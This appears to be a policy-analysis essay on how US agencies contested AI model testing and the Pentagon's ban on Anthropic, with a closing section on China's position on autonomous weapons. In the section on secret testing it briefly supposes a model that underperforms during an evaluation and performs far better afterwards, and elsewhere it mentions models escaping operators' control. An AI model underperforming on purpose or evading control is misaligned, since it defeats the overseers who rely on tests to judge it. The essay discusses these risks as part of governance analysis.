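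The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting Cairncross, CISA's director, the president's science adviser and Pentagon officials. Commerce has input into designing the process but is not listed as having a part in the decision.

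A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement.

By making models' hacking ability the measure, the order largely decided who would control testing. It does not mention the nuclear laboratories, which had done two years of classified testing. The Treasury has little history with AI, but it is one of the three lead departments and runs a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Its role probably owes more to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's standing with Trump than to any expertise in the department.

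### The pause and the foreigner ban

Later in June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies put the order into effect, according to press reports cited by the Asia Society. The pause may have been narrow or brief. NIST's page lists a public assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and the assessment still carries the centre's old name. CAISI must therefore have finished it between mid-June and the autumn renaming, so either the pause had ended or it did not cover Chinese models. The second possibility would matter more, because CAISI could then publish the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones.

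In June, Commerce also showed that it did have power over models when it used US export law to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model. That law can treat access by a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. The department said adversaries might "jailbreak" the model, or trick it past its safeguards. Asia Society analysts identify the model as Fable 5, while the Inquirer refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

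Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported on 16 June that more than 30 people from industry and universities had signed a letter asking the administration to free the model. They cited international competition and the need to patch networks. The government lifted the ban after two weeks without a public explanation.

The Commerce Department imposed the ban, the harshest measure of the year, so the contest was not simply between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. Within the department, CAISI has the expertise and the export-control staff have the authority, but nothing public shows whether the export-control staff consulted CAISI. The ban also made the June order's voluntary access look less voluntary, because developers now knew what else the government could do if they declined to cooperate.

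### From August to October

At the start of August, officials called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them that the government would review new models to make sure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. This went further than the June order, which dealt only with cyber capabilities, and biology is far outside the NSA's speciality. The review exempted open models, whose code anyone can download and alter. An executive who had heard the plan objected that these could be just as dangerous. Many open models are Chinese, so CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 covers a type of model that the secret process exempts.

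Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 27 August DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The request for "all" models goes well beyond the order, which offers access only to covered ones. The agency could be trying to expand its authority, but the request could also follow from its job of deciding which models are covered, since it can hardly place a model below the threshold without examining it.

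In late September the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that promises stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord also made the industry a contender for the job of testing AI models.

On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the Super Intelligence Force, putting him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*), and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

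At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force divided up the work and did not discuss any new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the companies' accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, will build the system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the task force is concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

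Commerce has meanwhile continued its open work. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported that in July NIST launched a testbed for comparing AI models, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety. On 28 October the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. The agencies seem to be dividing the work by secrecy, with Commerce doing the unclassified testing while the most important decisions are made elsewhere.

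### The case for Commerce and the case for the NSA

Supporters of Commerce can point to the expertise of CAISI's testers, who deal regularly with the leading laboratories and know how to interpret benchmark results and how a model's behaviour changes with the way a company deploys it. CAISI's remit also extends beyond hacking, which matters if the danger turns out to be a biological virus or a model that escapes its operators' control. Developers accepted its tests voluntarily, whereas the Asia Society's analysts report that many in the industry dislike the idea of a classified evaluation.

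The claim that CAISI is independent is weaker. Its mandate includes assessing foreign rivals' systems, guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An office with those duties is not neutral, and the White House has already removed one of its heads. CAISI can instead offer work that outsiders can check.

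The case for having the NSA test models is that the government most wants to know whether a model could break into a particular protected system, and only people who know that system's weaknesses can write the test. If CAISI published the level at which a model becomes dangerous, it might also reveal what American hackers can do and which defences they think they can beat. The NSA can also compare a model with the tools that hostile services already have, to avoid raising an alarm over an ability that every rival possesses.

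However, the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and it has been experimenting with Mythos. If it sees a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners, it could use the time to warn defenders or to find new ways into foreign networks. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models, but the framework that would set those limits is unpublished, so a company cannot show its customers a published commitment that the NSA will only examine its models.

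Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust the companies to define safety for themselves. He expects them to form a self-regulating body, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and wants a national laboratory such as Sandia to carry the security agencies' concerns to it. His choice of a laboratory is notable for a former NSA official. Sandia's staff already hold clearances, and the laboratory does not spy on anyone. A laboratory could play a similar role for CAISI, though Nguyen does not propose that.

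I would give the decision on hacking to people with the NSA's knowledge and the rest of the testing to CAISI,

 since each lacks what the other has.

### What changes when the test becomes secret

DualChem is a public test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Experts wrote the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 per cent. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

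Scale withholds the questions because models can learn a widely available test and then score well without being any safer. The test can still be public, because readers learn who ran it, what it measured and how the models did, and a rival laboratory can build its own version and see whether the results agree.

Under the June order, the threshold is also secret, and developers and researchers receive the results only "as appropriate". The public does not know which companies take part. Suppose a model performs badly during the test, the NSA rates it as harmless, and it then performs far better. Outside researchers could not spot the mistake, since they would not know the test had taken place. If officials were lenient with a favoured company or harsh with one that had angered the White House, only the company, a few cleared officials and the congressional committees that oversee intelligence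 could object.

Classifying a test therefore removes most of what Feaver calls "fire alarms", the outside observers who alert leaders to problems. Leaders would have to audit the testers instead, and no published document provides for such audits.

Secrecy protects American methods, and it also benefits safety. A company told privately that its model can break into a power station has time to fix the problem before criminals hear of it. Publishing the result after the fix would keep most of that benefit, so this is a better argument for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy.

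### The Nvidia reversal as a test

Unlike the evidence so far, the 2025 decision on chip sales to China suggests that American AI policy does not come out of bargaining among agencies. That April, the administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling one of the last such chips it could still offer in China. Officials treated the sales as a threat to national security until July, when Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the Oval Office and then allowed the sales as long as the government received a share of the revenue.

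A strict bureaucratic account explains this poorly. No agency is known to have gained power or lost an argument between April and July, and the price looks like a deal made by the president. The case fits Krasner's view that the president chooses whom to listen to, and here he listened to someone outside the government. However, the evidence is only a sequence of events. Sacks was already arguing inside the White House that the world should depend on American technology, so Huang may have settled a question that was already close.

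The rest of the chip story fits the bureaucratic account better. The administration also revoked a Biden-era rule that had limited sales of the most powerful chips to countries other than close allies. Officials promised a replacement and then clashed over what it should contain. Trump had settled the question he cared about but left this one to the departments, and it remained unresolved. In the meantime, some American companies concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China.

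Model testing followed a similar course. A single intervention by Sacks stopped the order on 21 May, but Trump signed almost the same text twelve days later, with its arrangements for classified tests intact. The president could decide alone whether to sign, but he needed the agencies to design a process, and they had already written one. When he does follow a matter closely, officials move fast. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes senior NASA officials hurrying staff to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the agency's communications and digital systems.

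In these episodes the agencies mostly fought over what official policy would be, and none defied it. The policy changed several times within a few months. A foreign government that took the June order's voluntary scheme as settled would have misjudged what happened in August, and one that took the foreigner ban as settled would have been wrong within two weeks.

Clayton's appointment is hard to classify for the same reason. Trump may have chosen him with little regard for his office, so the appointment may not be the victory for the intelligence agencies that it appears to be. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and he had been director of national intelligence for only a few months. If he left and the next director kept the AI work, that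 would be better evidence that the intelligence agencies had won it.

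## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and the agencies that kept using its models

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. By August the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in foreign ones. The agencies that fought over model testing had disagreed about what the policy should be, whereas the NSA departed from a policy that was already clear.

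The Pentagon made its AI policy through procurement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, describes how it did so. On 9 January Hegseth instructed his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs gives up any limits stricter than the law, and one that refuses loses the Pentagon as a customer. Once the main suppliers have signed, the clause works as a national rule on what an AI company may refuse to do for the military. Hegseth did not need Congress or the State Department to approve it.

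Such a rule holds only while the buyer can do without the seller. In February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors to choose from. He seems to have been right about most uses of Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, but that stopped being true for the NSA when the company announced Mythos in April.

### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those exclusions in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon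 asked Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude went onto the department's GenAI.mil platform. Pentagon officials told The New York Times that Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions. After months of talks, only the two exclusions remained.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not address some of what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

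Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use the missiles it makes, and that decisions about force belong to officials who answer to an elected president. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception, and that a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a company to answer. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use.

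Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case more moderately than Hegseth did. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military a system its missions depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

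### The Pentagon's own rules

A promise to allow "all lawful uses" excludes only what existing rules prohibit, and American rules do not prohibit autonomous weapons. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which was in force when the dispute began, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment". For most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the weapon reaches the forces. The first group includes the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds.

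The directive doesn't require these reviews for weapons that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

The Pentagon could fairly say that it already had a process for deciding which autonomous weapons were fit to use, run by people who know more about combat than any software company. Anthropic could answer that the directive behind that process is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite, as Trump's June memorandum told it to do. A contract term would have stayed in force after a rewrite, and the directive gives a supplier no right to object.

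The two sides may also have disagreed more in principle than over any actual weapon. According to the Times, Amodei objected to weapons without ultimate human control. A supervised missile-defence system could therefore be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition and still be acceptable to Anthropic.

Anthropic had the better argument on reliability, because a developer usually knows more than its customer about how a model fails, but the Pentagon had the better argument on authority, because a government cannot let each supplier set its own rules of war. These arguments support an ordinary parting, in which the company declines to sell for some uses and the government buys elsewhere, but not what Hegseth did next.

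### The order goes down the hierarchy

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

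Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, on social media, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a defence contractor from using Claude to answer customers' questions. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for this wider boycott. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that the government had never before applied the designation to a domestic company.

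Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote the four-page risk assessment on 2 March, although Pentagon regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence, who also supervises the NSA on the secretary's behalf. That office might have given more weight to what the NSA could lose, though Mythos was not yet public. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

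Civilian agencies dropped Anthropic faster than the Pentagon did, though few of them had any dispute with the company. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury dropped Claude within a week, and the nuclear security agency whose laboratories had tested Anthropic's models sent the company stop-work orders.

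The pressure also reached private firms. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one of its partners switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that a lasting ban would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. These are the company's own figures, but the government did not rebut them.

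On 26 March, Lin issued an injunction that barred the agencies in the lawsuit from carrying out the order, but she left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. Anthropic was also challenging a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Anthropic, while the civilian agencies under the injunction could not enforce the ban.

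### The Air Force's two letters

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September. Contractors that did not comply would risk losing all their Pentagon business. The deadline fell exactly 180 days after the 5 March memo, so the Air Force seems to have been passing on the department's timetable.

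Within a month the Pentagon told the same contractors to "stand by". They did not have to remove anything for the time being, and the guidance might change again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official told the Times that the pause was temporary and the department's order was absolute.

The apparent retreat in the second letter was hardly a departure from policy, because the Air Force was waiting for the courts. The letter does show that the Pentagon's power as a buyer is weaker outside its own networks. The Pentagon can replace a model on its own network, and its officials say that nearly all the military systems that used Claude now run on other models and that Maven no longer uses Anthropic's tools. Contractors have a harder job, because Claude may have helped to write code deep inside their products. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis"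 and had no clear guidance on such cases.

### The NSA keeps Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban. The company offered it first for defensive work because of its hacking ability. A former official told the Times that "panic set in," because the Pentagon had just barred itself from what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet.

Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". The NSA kept using Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis, while the Pentagon still barred Claude from intelligence analysis and code writing.

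The Pentagon could impose the ban with little disruption because it could replace most of what Claude did for it. Mythos made the ban more disruptive for one agency, the NSA. Anthropic got its model back into use there without giving up either exclusion. The NSA only had to show that its own mission would suffer, and did not have to win an argument about autonomous weapons. A purchasing ban is vulnerable to such claims because each user can ask for an exception on grounds unrelated to the reason for the ban.

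Meanwhile, on 17 April, senior White House officials and Anthropic's Amodei discussed working together on Mythos. At about the same time, the press reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules under which agencies could use the model, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The rules were slow to appear. On 10 June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies pressing for the new tools while the White House kept silent.

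Two weeks later DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that the White House had narrowed the exception. The limits came in the same month as the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users, so the White House may have been more worried about the model's spread than about the NSA. In August the NSA was still using versions of Mythos.

### Two officials, two days

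On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

Each man was speaking for his office. Lutnick was at a G20 meeting on innovation, where he had shared a stage with one of Anthropic's founders, and his department wants foreigners to buy American AI. Michael was defending a designation based on his own memo. On the day he posted, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's ruling against the first designation should not sway the court, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Both statements can be accurate, because the second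 designation was still in force and did not require the Commerce Department to distrust Anthropic.

Other civilian offices were already closer to Lutnick's position. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and again in July. But the government's contradictory positions could deter companies from building on Claude. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that firms might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target.

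### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had used two statutes, which define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
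| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the ban was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or change a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before installing it. By the summer the government's lawyers had dropped the claim about mid-operation interference and were arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

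The exception for Mythos then hurt the Pentagon in court. Lin reasoned that a government that truly feared sabotage would not be discussing sensitive projects with the supposed saboteur. The NSA had a reasonable need for the model, but the exception became evidence that the department did not believe its own designation.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, read the 2018 law as covering any manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic meant well. The majority did not consider the lack of a remote "kill switch" decisive, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting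 in court arguments* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited its meaning to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagree on motive. Lin concluded that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin's evidence seems stronger. Hegseth's announcement dwelt on Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and the Pentagon had accepted the contract terms for two years. But the refusal was also necessary for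 the ban, since the ban came a day later.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it does, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects the company from the government-wide ban.

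### Defiance, drift or tacit approval?

The tests for telling these apart ask whether the NSA had an instruction, whether leaders knew what it was doing, and how they responded.

The NSA certainly knew of an instruction to stop using Anthropic's products, because Trump's post covered every agency and the memo of 5 March covered every part of the Pentagon. It is less clear what the instruction still required by April. Lin's injunction had stopped the agencies from enforcing Trump's order and Hegseth's first designation, but the second designation remained in force. The Pentagon had also given itself until September to finish removing Anthropic's products. A lawyer could argue that the NSA was still within that period, though starting to use a new model is hard to reconcile with phasing out a supplier.

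White House officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April, and they must have known that the NSA had access because they restricted it in June. Drift is therefore a poor explanation for the NSA's access, although it fits the confusion among civilian agencies that were waiting for guidance in early June.

No public account describes anyone at the NSA losing a post or being reprimanded over Mythos. Officials cut back the access and then let some of it continue, which is how leaders treat a programme they want to control. If the NSA had been defying them, they would normally have made a visible attempt to stop it.

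The best reading is therefore that the White House tacitly approved. The Times report does not identify who gave permission, and Hegseth's role depends on the answer. If the White House overruled him, the NSA was obeying the higher of its two superiors, and he could not prevent an exception to his absolute ban. If his own office agreed, he accepted an exception while his officials told reporters there was none. Asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour, Michael replied, "not at the Department of War". That suggests resistance at the top of the Pentagon, but he was talking about the company's standing, not the NSA. Nothing public shows what Trump knew.

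Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people with a stake in the story. NSA officials who want to keep Mythos have reason to call it essential, and former officials may enjoy describing the panic. Pentagon officials gain from saying that the removal is nearly complete. The written sources are less independent than they look, since Lin's order and FedScoop both rely on press reports for the NSA's use of the model. However, Lin listed those reports among the undisputed facts, and the government, which had every reason to deny them, offered no evidence to explain its dealings over Mythos. The NSA's use of the model is therefore well established by the standards of reporting on spy agencies, but the claim that the agency could not manage without it comes from people who wanted to keep it.

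Evidence that the NSA's access rests on a signed exception, of the kind Trump's June memorandum allows, could still change how this case is classified. If such an exception exists, the agency has been following its orders all along, and what Pentagon officials say in public differs from those orders.

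## Separate chains of command in China

The NSA and the Pentagon officials who wanted to drop Anthropic worked under the same defense secretary. In China, the diplomats who discuss limits on autonomous weapons and the officers who test those weapons have no common superior except Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party. The Foreign Ministry can therefore say one thing while the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does another, without anyone disobeying an order.

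### The lines upward

China's ruling party stands above the government, whose cabinet is the State Council. Sheehan writes that real power lies with the party, which works through direct reporting lines and party committees inside state bodies. Ministries that deal with AI therefore answer to both the State Council and a party commission, a small group of top leaders that handles one subject.

Some agencies also serve as the office of a party commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, staffs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency's AI rules began with political content. In 2023 the party revived a science and technology commission under Vice Premier Ding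 Xuexiang and made the science ministry its office.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, is formally part of Vice Premier Ding's portfolio. Its other patron is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who ran it until 2022 and whose protégé runs it now.

| Body | Main job on AI | Line upward |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulates: writes and enforces binding rules | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Cai Qi) |
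| NDRC | Plans: coordinates policy and spreads AI through the economy | State Council; Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission (Xi) |
| Science ministry | Advises leaders on research and funds it | State Council; Central Science and Technology Commission (Ding) |
| Foreign Ministry | Negotiates | State Council; Central Foreign Affairs Commission (Xi) |
| Police and state security ministries | Enforce network security; test for cyber weaknesses | State Council; the party's security commissions |
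| PLA | Develops, buys and uses military AI | Central Military Commission (Xi) |

The army's chain of command bypasses the State Council and all the commissions that oversee the civilian bodies. The Ministry of National Defence mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops. The Central Military Commission has its own science and technology commission, which since 2018 has run small "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. These groups look for useful commercial inventions and put their makers in touch with military users. An assessment of a start-up's new AI product can therefore reach Xi without passing through a civilian ministry. China's general data rules do not cover the PLA, and it is unclear whether the civilian AI rules do.

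### Why the negotiators cannot give orders

In China, a ministry cannot issue binding orders to another body of equal rank, and the Central Military Commission has the same rank as the State Council. Suppose an ambassador in Geneva wanted to promise that the PLA would stop testing armed drone swarms. The request would have to go from the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control to the foreign minister, then to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and then to Xi, who could make it an order as chairman of the military commission. At any stage, an official might decide that it was not worth a leader's time. Asking the PLA informally would be quicker, but the PLA could ignore the request without breaking any rule.

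The same problem affects information passed down to the diplomats. They learn what the army is testing if the army chooses to tell them or a leader above both insists.

The security ministries are also hard to instruct. Cai Qi holds positions in the party's national security commission and chairs its cyberspace commission, so analysts at the Asia Society expect warnings about AI from these bodies to reach Xi quickly. The Commerce Ministry, which also negotiates, has some power through export controls, but the National Development and Reform Commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology.

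The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy across the ministry, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The department's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, lists seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025. Judging by the titles, only one, a submission to the United Nations in April 2025, is specifically about military AI. The ministry relies on outsiders, such as an institute at Tsinghua University, for technical advice.

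### The position on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In December 2016 China supported adding a binding protocol on such weapons to the treaty. On 13 April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, which would leave states free to develop and build the weapons. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) noted that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

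A few days earlier China had also submitted a definition, which it repeated in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

- It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
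- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China proposed a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Under the proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. Each state would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

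The ban covers only weapons that have all of these traits. The Harpy drone, which hunts for radars by itself, would be legal because it attacks only radars and does not learn. A drone that picked out and killed individual people in a crowd would also be legal if its software stayed the same after launch. Some weapons would fit neither category. A weapon that attacked only tanks but could not be recalled would not count as unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets, or as acceptable, because nobody could suspend it.

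No commander would want a weapon with all of these traits, because one that cannot be stopped and kills regardless of target endangers the army that launches it.

China's 2022 paper no longer contains the phrase about use, but it recommends following the treaty's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol prohibits using or transferring such lasers, but not developing or storing them. A similar ban would keep the distinction between use and development that the delegation drew in 2018.

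Chinese delegates reject the charge that the definition is narrow. Those interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* thought rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States. That is a fair defence of the second trait, but it does not explain why a weapon without oversight must also be unstoppable and indiscriminate before a ban applies.

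China's position has barely changed since. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako finds that its five-part threshold stayed the same through the 2025 meetings. China says it will support negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", by which it means after states agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution urging faster work towards a binding instrument. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) called for balancing "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

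In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee that weapons "must remain under human control" (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026). The following month the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating rules, but agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) blames those two countries for the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, counts China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. China risked little by doing so, since Russia was already refusing and the consensus rule would have let China reject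 any definition it disliked.

### What the army wants and buys

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping stages: mechanization, informatization (the use of information technology) and "intelligentization" (the application of AI and other advanced technologies to war). In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who once led the military's science and technology commission, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown study, Bresnick (2024) found that many Chinese military writers expect swarms of drones, faster decisions and far fewer soldiers on the battlefield. But the PLA has published no guidance on how it would fight such a war, and Bresnick thinks its terms are deliberately vague.

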